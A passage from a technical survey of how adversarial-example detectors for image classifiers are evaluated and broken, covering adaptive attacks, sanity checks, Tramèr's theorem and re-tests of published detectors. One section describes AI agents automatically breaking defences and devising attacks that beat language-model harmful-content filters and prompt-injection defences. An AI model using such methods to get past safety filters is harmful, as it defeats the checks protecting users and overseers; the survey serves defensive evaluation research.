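An attack on a classifier and detector together usually minimises

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

within the perturbation budget. L is low when the classifier gives the wrong label, g is the detector's score, and λ sets how much the second goal counts. If λ is too small, the attack produces wrong labels that the detector flags. If it is too large, the images pass the detector but keep their correct labels. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that the best λ can also change during the attack, so there may be no single value that works from start to finish.

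"Perturbation waste" occurs when an altered image meets one goal (fooling the classifier or passing the detector) by a wide margin and misses the other. Suppose the L2 budget is 5, and an image needs a change of 4 in one direction to fool the classifier and 3 in a perpendicular direction to pass the detector. Together they use the full budget, since √(4² + 3²) = 5. An attack that moves 4 in the detector's direction has only 3 left for the classifier, 1 less than it needs, so it fails even though an adversarial example exists.

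Yin and colleagues tested their own system with an adaptive attack that was weaker than it could have been. The system has one detector for each class and consults only the detector for the class the classifier predicts. Once the attack had fooled the classifier, it tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, although only one of them mattered. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time. They changed the image just enough for the classifier to predict that class, then used the rest of the perturbation budget to raise the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. Their attack lowered the system's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11% at an FPR of 5%.

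Bryniarski and colleagues' attack works on only one goal at each step, so it doesn't need the weight λ. A second version also removes the part of each step that would undo progress on the other goal. This helps when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because otherwise the attack can keep reversing its own steps.

### How a first adaptive attack failed on the dropout detector

Feinman and colleagues' randomised detector, which measures how much the network's answers vary under dropout (switching off random units), shows how much the result can depend on the attacker's objective. If F₁(x), …, F_L(x) are the lists of probabilities from L runs, the uncertainty is

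U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) · Σ Fᵣ(x)‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This equals the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. For example, if a two-class network gives the first class a probability of 0.95 on one run and 0.75 on another, each class has a variance of 0.01 and U is 0.02. Carlini and Wagner used 0.02 as the threshold on MNIST.

Against an attacker who didn't know about the detector, it flagged 75% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then tried an adaptive attack that had worked on detectors built from a second neural network. They treated "adversarial" as an extra class with the score

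(1 + U(x) − τ) × (highest score of any ordinary class).

When U is above the threshold τ, the multiplier is greater than 1 and the extra class has the highest score. An attack that gives a chosen ordinary class the highest score should therefore fool both the classifier and the detector. But the detector still flagged 60% of the resulting examples. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported that the detector caught most attacks even when the attacker knew everything about it.

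The objective matched the attacker's goal, but gradient descent couldn't optimise it well. The right value for c, the balancing constant in the Carlini-Wagner attack, depends on the size of the loss's gradient. The network's raw scores change fairly evenly, but U depends on probabilities, which barely change when the network is confident. In a two-class network, the gradient of a probability with respect to the gap between the raw scores is p(1 − p). This gradient is 0.25 when the scores are equal, about 0.007 when they are 5 apart, and about 0.00005 when they are 10 apart. A value of c that suits one stage of the attack can therefore be thousands of times too large or too small at another.

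Carlini and Wagner then dropped U from the objective and instead used their attack on many random versions of the network at once, which uses only the raw scores. If every version gives the same label with high confidence, the answers hardly vary, so U is low even though the attack never calculates it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST, 90% of the images made on one network also worked on another trained on different data, and 98% did with 15% more distortion.

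### Sanity checks

The first attempt on the dropout detector failed for a reason that wasn't clear from its headline number. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can find such problems. For a detector, the evaluator should apply them to the joint success rate at a fixed threshold, because an attack can fool the classifier every time and still be poor at evading the detector.

| What should happen | Likely fault if it doesn't |
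|---|---|
| A larger budget never lowers the success rate | The attack uses the extra budget badly |
| With no limit on the change, success reaches 100% | Someone has applied the attack incorrectly |
| Iterative attacks beat single-step attacks | The iterative attack has an error or too large a step |
| Gradient attacks beat gradient-free attacks | The defence masks its gradients |
| Doubling the number of iterations changes nothing | The attack stopped too early |
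| An adaptive attack clearly beats one that ignores the defence | The adaptation misses the part of the defence that matters |

An attack can easily fail the first check when the defense includes a detector. If the attack always uses its full budget, it may produce more wrong labels as the budget grows, but larger changes are often easier to flag, so the joint success rate can fall. That drop reflects a weakness in the attack, because an attacker allowed a change of 8/255 could have kept the image that worked at 4/255.

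Without a limit on the size of the change, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with an ordinary picture of a dog that the classifier labels "dog" and the detector accepts. Such pictures are easy to find for any detector with a tolerable FPR, so a joint success rate that levels off at 70% shows that the attack is too weak. Readers can sometimes spot this fault from the published results alone. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined combined a generative classifier with a detector. Its designers allowed an L∞ change of 0.5 on MNIST, enough to turn every digit into the same grey square, but their attacks still didn't reduce accuracy to zero.

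Gradient-free attacks see only the system's outputs and estimate which changes help by trying many of them. A gradient attack has more information, so it should do better. Tramèr and colleagues found an exception in k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values survive, so the loss jumps from one flat step to another and the gradient describes only the step the picture is on. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version with adversarial training, but had not tried attacks that estimate gradients from the outputs or use only the final label. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture at each step of the attack, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

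Randomised defences complicate this check because the gradient-free attacks available in 2019 worked poorly on them. If both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks fail on a detector like the dropout detector, the evaluator has learned little. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness at one value, making sure the attack succeeds, and then gradually restoring the randomness. If the attack fails even with the randomness fixed, it probably contains an error.

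The number of iterations an attack needs depends on the defence. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million steps. Gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. The k-Winners-Take-All evaluation used 20 to 40 steps, so its attacks may have stopped before converging.

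The evaluator has to make these comparisons image by image. Suppose a gradient attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack succeeds on 40, including 25 on which the gradient attack failed. Something is probably blocking the gradient attack on those 25 images, even though its total is higher, as expected. The evaluator should look for what the 25 images have in common and fix the gradient attack.

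An unusually large gap between the success rates of two similar attacks can also reveal an error. Hu and colleagues, who designed another of the thirteen defences, reported that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and over 32% with another, when the gap is normally a few percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code's version of PGD left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. With one of the losses, a confident network's gradient can be 100,000 times smaller than an uncertain one's, so without that step the attack hardly changed the image.

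Carlini and colleagues warn against judging a defence by whether it satisfies every item on their checklist, because some useless defences would do so and some of the strongest defences they knew of didn't.

### Planting an adversarial example

Sanity checks can reveal signs of trouble in an attack's results. Zimmermann and colleagues propose a more direct test: changing the system so that an adversarial example definitely exists, then seeing whether the attack finds one. The test keeps the detector and all but the last layer of the classifier, so whatever hinders the attack on the real system should also hinder it on the changed one.

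For each clean image, the regular version of the test works as follows:

1. The evaluator draws many random altered versions well inside the budget, 999 in most of the experiments, and adds the clean image to them.
2. The evaluator draws another altered version at the very edge of the budget, and redraws it until the detector accepts it. This is the planted example.
3. The classifier processes all these images up to its last layer, which gives a list of features for each one.
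4. The evaluator trains a new last layer with two classes, one for the inner images and one for the planted example. If it can't separate them perfectly, the evaluator skips this clean image.
5. The evaluator runs the original attack, with its original settings, on the new classifier and the unchanged detector. The attack passes on this image if it finds any version within the budget that gets the second label and that the detector accepts.

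The test score is the share of images on which the attack passes. Since every image has at least one adversarial example, a perfect attack would score 1. Zimmermann and colleagues require 0.95.

The evaluator also runs an attack that guesses at random within the budget. If guessing often succeeds, the test is too easy to show anything about the real attack. The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner images or by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted example, which leaves a smaller region for the attack to find. The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest setting, ease it until the attack succeeds almost every time, and then check that random guessing succeeds much less often.

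In the regular test, the detector may accept nearly every image near the clean one because it was built for a different classifier. An attack can then pass while ignoring the detector. The inverted test addresses this by having the evaluator plant an example that the detector flags and then reverse the detector's decisions. To pass, the attack has to find an image that gets the second label and that the original detector would reject.

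Suppose an attack ignores the detector but always gets the second label, and the detector accepts 90% of the images with that label. The attack would score about 0.9 on the regular test and 0.1 on the inverted one. If the detector accepted only 10% of those images, the scores would be reversed. The two scores of such an attack should add up to about 1, so only an attack that responds to the detector's decisions can do well on both tests.

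Zimmermann and colleagues applied both versions of the test to a detector by Yang and colleagues, which nobody had independently re-tested. The attack used in the detector's original evaluation scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. The sum, 0.89, is about what one would expect from an attack that ignores the detector, and this attack had indeed targeted only the classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with a version of PGD that also makes the picture's features resemble those of an ordinary picture. The new attack scored 0.99 and, at an FPR of 5%, reduced the system's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

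The test also revealed a problem with a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that does not use a detector. The original attack on this defence scored 0.04. Some of the network's layers kept updating their statistics during the evaluation, so the network changed while the attack was running. When those layers were frozen and the attack ran for 75 steps instead of 20, it scored 1.0, and accuracy on attacked images fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

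Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, three of which were detectors, and eleven evaluations failed. Stronger attacks broke all thirteen defences, so every evaluation was too weak and the test missed two. In one of these, the attack tried to move each picture away from the label the classifier gave it, even when that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't catch this error because its two-class classifier labels every clean image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and changing the settings didn't make the test harder.

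A failed test shows only that the evaluation gives no reason to trust the defence, which may still be strong. The test can also be stricter than necessary, since four of the improved attacks broke their targets but scored below 0.95. They may have scored low because they weren't the best possible attacks, or because the planted examples were harder to find than the real ones.

The test also doesn't suit every design, because the evaluator has to retrain the classifier's last stage. This is straightforward for an ordinary neural network but may be impossible for a classifier based on a generative model. Designers of unusual systems would need to build their own version of the test. All thirteen defences were for L∞ budgets, and the scores come from CIFAR-10.

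### Why thirteen adaptive evaluations failed

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail. But they show that reviewers at leading conferences accepted adaptive evaluations that were too weak. The designers of twelve of the defences confirmed that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

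The designers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, or kept adding terms to the loss. Hu and colleagues' detector, for example, rejects a picture if random noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much or if an attack takes too many steps to change its label. Their adaptive attack used a loss with four terms, two of which had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the picture until the classifier gave it a wrong label with high confidence, then blended it with the original, searching for a mixture that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero with no detections.

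Another detector, by Roth and colleagues, adds noise to a picture and checks how the classifier's raw scores change. It flags the picture if noise easily pushes it into another class or if the classifier is abnormally confident. Roth and colleagues' own adaptive attack averaged over the noise. This produced pictures that noise did not easily push into another class, but the classifier was still too confident on them. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the raw scores match those of an ordinary picture from another class. When they averaged this objective over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector flagged nothing, compared with the 71.4% detection rate that Roth and colleagues had claimed.

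In every case, the attack that worked was simpler than the designers' own. Tramèr and colleagues consider simplicity an advantage because when a simple attack fails, there are fewer possible causes to investigate. They also want a consistent loss, where a better value always brings the attack closer to success. Yin and colleagues' loss for a second version of their system wasn't consistent. It improved as the highest score among the wrong classes rose, so an attack could improve it by raising every class's score equally, which leaves the label unchanged.

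Knowing when to stop looking for a better attack is harder. Tramèr and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' system to zero, but thought their result was close to the true value. The system is simple and shows no sign of masked gradients, and running the attack for 200 iterations with 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. These are reasonable grounds for confidence, but they don't rule out a better attack.

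Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. They also compared their attacks with AutoAttack, a collection of standard attacks that runs without tuning. AutoAttack had been applied to four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely. Such tools also can't be applied directly to many detectors.

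This argument holds for any fixed attack. It is less convincing for a program that can read a defence's code, suggest why an attack failed and write a new attack. The researchers did these steps by hand, and no program could do them in 2020.

### What AI agents have achieved

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work. They found 211 distinct defences with public code among more than 600,000 papers, and managed to run those from 46 papers. This gave 51 implementations, because some papers contain several defences and some defences have more than one implementation. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

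For each defence, the AI agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of them. It first gets the defence running, then makes it differentiable so that gradients are available, then tries FGSM to see whether those gradients are useful, and finally extends the attack to many steps. An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half its value on clean images.

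Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of those with real research code. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 54% of the course defences and 21% of the research ones. The newer model got 31 of the 51 research implementations running, made 22 differentiable, and got an FGSM attack working on 13 and a full attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

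The agents also had trouble with defences whose gradients don't help the attacker, a problem that misled many human evaluators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found a way round a gradient that existed but pointed in an unhelpful direction. In one case, it replaced a component that had no gradient with an invented one that just added up the pixels.

Even an ideal attacker may not achieve a perfect score, because the collection includes a few defences based on adversarial training, which does make networks more robust. The success criterion is also hard to meet against such defences. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network would count as unbroken because it kept just over half of its clean accuracy under PGD.

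Agents improved quickly within the year. In a later 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the course defences. These models are now more than a year old, so current agents can probably break more.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents instead try to improve the attack algorithm itself. They start with more than 30 published methods for attacking language models. They write a new variant, test it under a fixed computing budget, study the result and try again, usually without human help. The resulting algorithms beat all earlier methods, both on a model that screens messages for harmful content and on one trained to resist instructions hidden in its input. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known techniques, and agents that started with only one earlier method did much worse.

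*Claudini* argues that every new defence should be tested against at least this kind of automated search. That seems a sensible minimum, but the researchers gave the agents the loss to minimise. The dropout detector survived Carlini and Wagner's first attack because the attack's loss was unsuitable, and minimising an unsuitable loss more effectively may not help. An evaluator who uses agents to attack a detector should let them change the loss as well as the method of minimising it, and should measure their success by whether the images fool both the classifier and the detector.

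Agents are also finding weaknesses in deployed AI products. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), attacks that research agents discovered succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best automated search method.

Good evaluations are still not routine, despite better tools. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested twelve defences for language models and reached attack success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero. It describes adaptive testing of these defences as worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier, and recommends using both human and automated attackers.

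A short program can verify that an agent's attack succeeded by checking the size of the change, the label and the detector's decision. If the agent fails, the evaluator can give it the planted-example test before concluding anything about the detector.

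## Comparing a detection claim with what robust classifiers achieve

The planted-example test requires working code, but a reader who has only a detector's published numbers can still check whether they are plausible. A theorem by Tramèr converts them into a claim about an ordinary classifier. That claim is easier to judge because researchers have tested robust classifiers more thoroughly than detectors, so they have a better idea of what classifiers can achieve.

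Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Claim A is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Claim B is that a classifier that can also reject inputs has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Most researchers would doubt claim A, because the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at that budget when Tramèr wrote. The theorem shows that claim B, though it sounds less remarkable, implies claim A if we ignore the classifier's running time.

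### From a detector to a classifier

Let F be a classifier with a detector, and let β be its robust risk with detection at distance ε. The theorem says that F can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and whose robust risk at distance ε/2 is at most β. Given a picture x̂, which may have been attacked, the new classifier works like this:

1. It runs F on x̂. If F accepts the picture, it outputs F's label.
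2. If F rejects x̂, it searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that F accepts, and outputs the label F gives that one.
3. If there is no such picture, it outputs a random label.

To see why this works, suppose F is robust at distance ε on a clean picture x with label y. Then F accepts x with label y, and it accepts no input within ε of x with a wrong label. The attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If F accepts x̂, the label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If F rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂, because x itself is one. Any input it finds is within ε of x, so the label F gives it is correct.

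The search might find a different picture, x′. The triangle inequality says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

F accepts x′, which is within ε of x, so F must label it y. The new classifier is therefore correct wherever F is robust. It also gives the same label as F whenever F outputs one, so it is at least as accurate as F on clean images.

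The search makes the classifier slow because it may have to cover a huge number of pictures. Within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 picture, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, which gives up to 9^3072 pictures, or about 10^2931. A gradient search may find an accepted picture quickly, but it is not guaranteed to.

An evaluator can also attack the detector by trying to build the classifier, even if the search is unreliable. If the search starts from a picture that an attacker has moved by ε/2 and finds an accepted picture with a wrong label, the picture it finds is within ε of the original and counts as a joint success against F.

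Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. A code that repeats every bit three times can detect up to two errors and correct one. Its only valid messages are 000 and 111, so if noise flips one or two bits, the receiver sees a mixture such as 010 and knows something went wrong. A receiver who can assume at most one flip can also repair the message by choosing the nearer valid one, 000. In the analogy, a clean picture is a valid message, the attack is the noise, and the search for an accepted picture is the repair.

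Detection has an advantage over classification on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn any image into the same grey square, which no classifier can reliably label but a detector can reject.

### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector whose robust risk with detection at distance ε is at most β. The detector runs the classifier on an input x̂ and rejects x̂ if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label.

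Suppose the classifier is robust on x at distance ε/2. The system then accepts x with the correct label, y. If it also accepted some x̂ within ε of x with a wrong label, ŷ, the classifier would have to label every picture within ε/2 of x̂ as ŷ. But the picture halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier would have to label it both y and ŷ, which is impossible.

The proof of the converse requires a point halfway between two inputs, which always exists for L2 and L∞ distances. The converse can fail for L0, because two images that differ in exactly five pixels have no image within 2.5 pixels of both. The first theorem requires only the triangle inequality, so it holds for all three distances.

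The converse also loses more clean images, because the detector rejects those that lie near a boundary between classes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists one that correctly labels 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. The detector built from it would maintain 73.71% accuracy under attack at 16/255, but would reject about 20% of all clean images even though the classifier labels them correctly.

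Chen and colleagues' consistency check is an approximate version of this detector. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used the construction, with a search distance of ε/3, to guide the design of a system that also learns from the unlabelled test inputs. The system reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with the 66.6% they reported for the best classifier at the time. The best classifier on RobustBench now does almost as well without rejecting anything or seeing the test inputs in advance.

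Certified defences test the factor of two more directly. A certified classifier comes with a proof that its label stays the same for every picture within some distance, so weak attacks can't have inflated its results. Zhang and colleagues built one with 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 4/255. A robust classifier can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at twice the distance, so a slow detector could reach 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a fast certified detector that reaches 37% at 8/255. When both distances are doubled, the classifier reaches 33% at 8/255 and the detector reaches 32% at 16/255.

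The agreement is striking, but it comes from a single pair of defences. Tramèr also considers the comparison less meaningful for certified defences, because slow computation can definitely help with certification. Someone with unlimited time could certify any robust classifier by checking every image near a given input.

The theorem also extends some known limits on robust classifiers to detectors. If no classifier can have a robust risk below β at distance ε, no detector can have a robust risk with detection below β at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 in one such example, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Results on how much training data robustness requires extend to detectors this way, but proofs that finding a robust classifier would take too much computation don't, because the classifier in the theorem is itself slow.

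### The check, step by step

To apply the theorem to a published detector, a reader

1. takes the FPR, FNR and clean error at one threshold and subtracts their sum from 100%, which gives a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy with detection;
2. halves the perturbation budget, keeping the same distance measure;
3. finds the best robust accuracy that any classifier has reached on the same dataset at the halved budget;
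4. compares the two accuracies.

For Raghuram and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector, the first step gives the 56% worked out earlier, at an L2 budget of 4. The theorem would then give a slow classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of at that budget, by Rebuffi and colleagues, had 10% robust accuracy.

A gap like this means either that the detector's designers made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing, or that their evaluation was wrong. Tramèr thinks the second is more likely. He quotes a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed for doubtful mathematical proofs, which is that the method seems to give a much stronger result that its authors never discuss. Many detectors are also simple statistical tests on a network's internal features, which would be a surprising source of such a breakthrough.

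Randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and outputs the most common label, does better than the 10% baseline at this distance. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) lists certified accuracies at an L2 distance of 2 of 18.4% for a method from 2019 and 20.6% for its own. The 56% is still nearly three times the higher of these figures, so the conclusion about Raghuram and colleagues' detector stands, but a claim of 15% would have looked like a breakthrough only because the 10% baseline is weak.

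### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors, two of them on two datasets each, for a total of 16 comparisons. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than the best known classifier. The table gives 11 of the comparisons. Besides detectors already discussed, it includes those of Miller and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Ma and Liu, Jha and colleagues, Hendrycks and Gimpel, and Yu and colleagues.

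| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
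| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The two exceptions are the detectors of Roth and colleagues and of Jha and colleagues, whose claims were weaker than what classifiers had already achieved. The other twelve vary in how suspicious they are. Miller and colleagues' gap of 45 points is hard to dismiss, but a better baseline could eliminate the gaps of two points for Yu and colleagues and seven for Feinman and colleagues.

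Most of these designers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, which Tramèr considers the main reason for the implausible results. Some had run adaptive attacks that were probably too weak.

Tramèr chose detectors whose papers reported either a robust error or pairs of false-positive and false-negative rates, and left out papers that gave only an AUC because he saw no way to get a useful bound from it. The figure of 12 out of 14 is therefore not an estimate for all detectors.

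A very high AUC does allow a rough check. If FPR + FNR were at least c at every threshold, the ROC curve could never rise above the line TPR = 1 − c + FPR, and the area under it would be at most 1 − c²/2. So at some threshold,

FPR + FNR ≤ √(2 × (1 − AUC)).

An AUC of 0.99 guarantees a threshold where the false positive and false negative rates add up to at most 14%. With a clean error of 5%, the implied robust accuracy is at least 81%, which is high enough for a useful comparison with robust classifiers. An AUC of 0.90 only guarantees that the two rates add up to at most 45%, which would seldom lead to a contradiction.

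### Current baselines

Better classifiers could make the old detection claims look less extreme. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench rose from 66.56% for 2021 models to 73.71% for a 2024 model. Progress on the leaderboard then stopped. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no entry newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 model first on CIFAR-10.

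The leaderboard's "best known" column is the better one for this comparison because it accounts for attacks stronger than AutoAttack. The MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the leader, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

The leaderboard has no CIFAR-10 results at 4/255 or other halved budgets, but a classifier's robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. Its score at 8/255 is therefore a minimum for smaller budgets and a maximum for larger ones, and its clean accuracy is a maximum for all of them. These limits settle several cases:

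- Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 result implies 96% at 2/255. No model on the leaderboard labels more than 95.23% of even the clean images correctly, so the claim is still beyond the state of the art.
- Li and colleagues' result implies 80% at 13/255. A classifier that achieved this would also have at least 80% at 8/255 and would lead the table by more than six points.
- Hendrycks and Gimpel's result implies 76% on ImageNet at 5/255. Bunzel gives 62.12% as the best score at 4/255, so this claim also remains implausible.
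- Ma and Liu's ImageNet result implies 68% at 1/255, which no longer looks remarkable. The model with 62.12% at 4/255 labels 78.80% of clean images correctly, and its accuracy at 1/255 is probably above 68%.

The check still works against most of the large L∞ claims, but the last case shows that its result can become outdated. The leaderboard is less useful for L2 claims because its CIFAR-10 entries use an L2 budget of 0.5, where the best score is 87.28%. The halved L2 budgets in Tramèr's survey of CIFAR-10 detectors range from 0.85 to 2. Checking these claims requires attacking a published classifier at the right budget, as Tramèr did.

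Vashagh and Razavi-Far report enough numbers to check a recent detector. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their classifier had a clean error of 7.0%, and the detector had an FPR of 5.6% and missed up to 57.5% of successful adaptive L∞ attacks. The implied robust accuracy is about 100 − (7.0 + 5.6 + 57.5) = 30% at 4/255, far below what robust classifiers achieve, so the claim is plausible. Under their L2 attack with a budget of 3, the detector missed 95.6%, so the three rates add up to more than 100% and the bound implies nothing about robust accuracy.

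A detection claim may be plausible even if the detector isn't worth using. The detector should also be compared with a robust classifier that never rejects anything, at the full perturbation budget rather than half of it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and their targeted attacks showed that the system's robust accuracy at 8/255 is about 41% at most. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18, trained without extra images, with 52.48% robust accuracy at the same budget. The system with the detector does better on clean images, accepting and correctly labeling at least 87% of them, compared with 85.71% for the robust classifier. The detector also leaves the original classifier unchanged.

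### Objections to the comparison

The most serious objection is that slow classifiers may be easier to make robust than fast ones. If so, a detector could imply a slow classifier with impressive robustness without being a breakthrough. Tramèr admits that nobody knows, but argues that robustness seems to be limited more by data than by computation. Schmidt and colleagues proved that on some artificial tasks, a more robust classifier needs more training examples, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. The theorem's classifier also uses its extra computation only when labelling an image, which should help less than unlimited computation during training.

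More recent results only partly fit this argument. The leading model on RobustBench trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, which supports the view that data is the bottleneck. But the leaderboard lists it as using no outside data, so its designers in effect used computation to make up for a lack of real photographs.

The *RobustBench* leaderboard can't show how well slow classifiers do, because it mostly leaves them out. It accepts only classifiers that use no randomness and run no optimisation loop when labelling a picture, except for some with provable guarantees. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude the others because such defences often hinder gradient attacks without making the classifier much more robust. Randomised smoothing, which commonly uses 100,000 noisy copies to certify one picture, suggests that slow methods can gain some robustness. It roughly doubled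 Tramèr's baseline at an L2 distance of 2, though it also involves different training. A detection claim that beats the baseline by a few points could therefore be true, but a gap of 40 points would require a much larger benefit from slow computation than anyone has shown.

Another objection is that the theorem concerns the worst attack within the budget, while most of the surveyed papers measured a few fixed attacks. A designer who claims only to catch ordinary PGD examples hasn't claimed a robust detector, so the theorem doesn't contradict that claim. The check is fair when a paper presents its detector as robust. It then shows that the measured FNR is probably far below the worst-case FNR, but evaluators still have to find an attack that succeeds.

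Passing the check is weak evidence in a detector's favour. Roth and colleagues' detector passed by 13 points, yet Tramèr and colleagues had broken it completely with an adaptive attack. The check can only catch claims that exceed what robust classifiers achieve, so it cannot distinguish a false claim of 66% from a true one.

The theorem doesn't cover some attacks because their size isn't a distance. An adversarial patch, for example, is a block of adjoining pixels that an attacker may fill with anything, and its size is the number of pixels it covers. Suppose an attacker puts a patch in the top left corner of a picture, and the theorem's classifier then searches by changing a patch of the same size in the bottom right. The result differs from the original in two separate patches. A detector that is robust to one patch of twice the size may still fail on this picture, so the proof doesn't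 work. Malware detection raises a similar problem, because an attacker may change a program by any amount as long as it still works, so there is no size limit to halve.

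## How re-testing changed the results of published detectors

A comparison with robust classifiers can show that a detection rate is implausible, but measuring how far off it is requires a new attack. Researchers have run such attacks on many published detectors, and the differences between the old and new results show how much each weakness in an evaluation can inflate a reported result.

Much of the evidence comes from Carlini and Wagner, who avoided selecting easy targets by testing the ten detectors in the first seven papers to propose them. The designers of seven of the ten did not release their code, even when asked, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those detectors, and the rebuilt versions may be weaker than the originals. Some later re-tests are more certain because they used the designers' own code.

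### Attacks that were too weak

Metzen and colleagues attach a second network to the classifier's inner layers and train it to recognise adversarial examples. When Carlini and Wagner tested this detector on CIFAR-10, it caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. They then used the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, still aimed only at the classifier. The detector was hard to train, and their best version caught 81% of the adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 28% of clean inputs. If one input in 100 were adversarial, only about 3% of the inputs it flagged would be adversarial.

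Xin Li and Fuxin Li built a chain of simple classifiers, one for each convolutional layer of the network. The system accepts a picture only if every classifier accepts it. On ImageNet, the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial examples made with L-BFGS, an early attack, with no false alarms. Against Carlini-Wagner examples, even after training on such examples, it had a TPR of 62% at an FPR of 37% on MNIST, and a TPR of 56% at an FPR of 40% on CIFAR-10.

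The chain rejects an input if any one of its stages does, so false alarms add up, and the overall false positive rate was 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the ImageNet test, so the change of dataset may explain part of the drop in performance, though they point out that ImageNet classifiers are easier to attack.

Grosse and colleagues proposed a detector that judges a set of pictures instead of a single one. It computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two sets are on average. It then shuffles the sets together many times to see how often a random split gives an equally large difference. The test found no significant difference between 100 Carlini-Wagner examples and clean digits. On CIFAR-10 it found none even with 10,000 examples, the entire test set.

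The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) also failed against an attack that ignored it. Ma and colleagues, who designed it, look at the distances r₁, …, r_k from an input to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean pictures, measured inside the network. The estimate is

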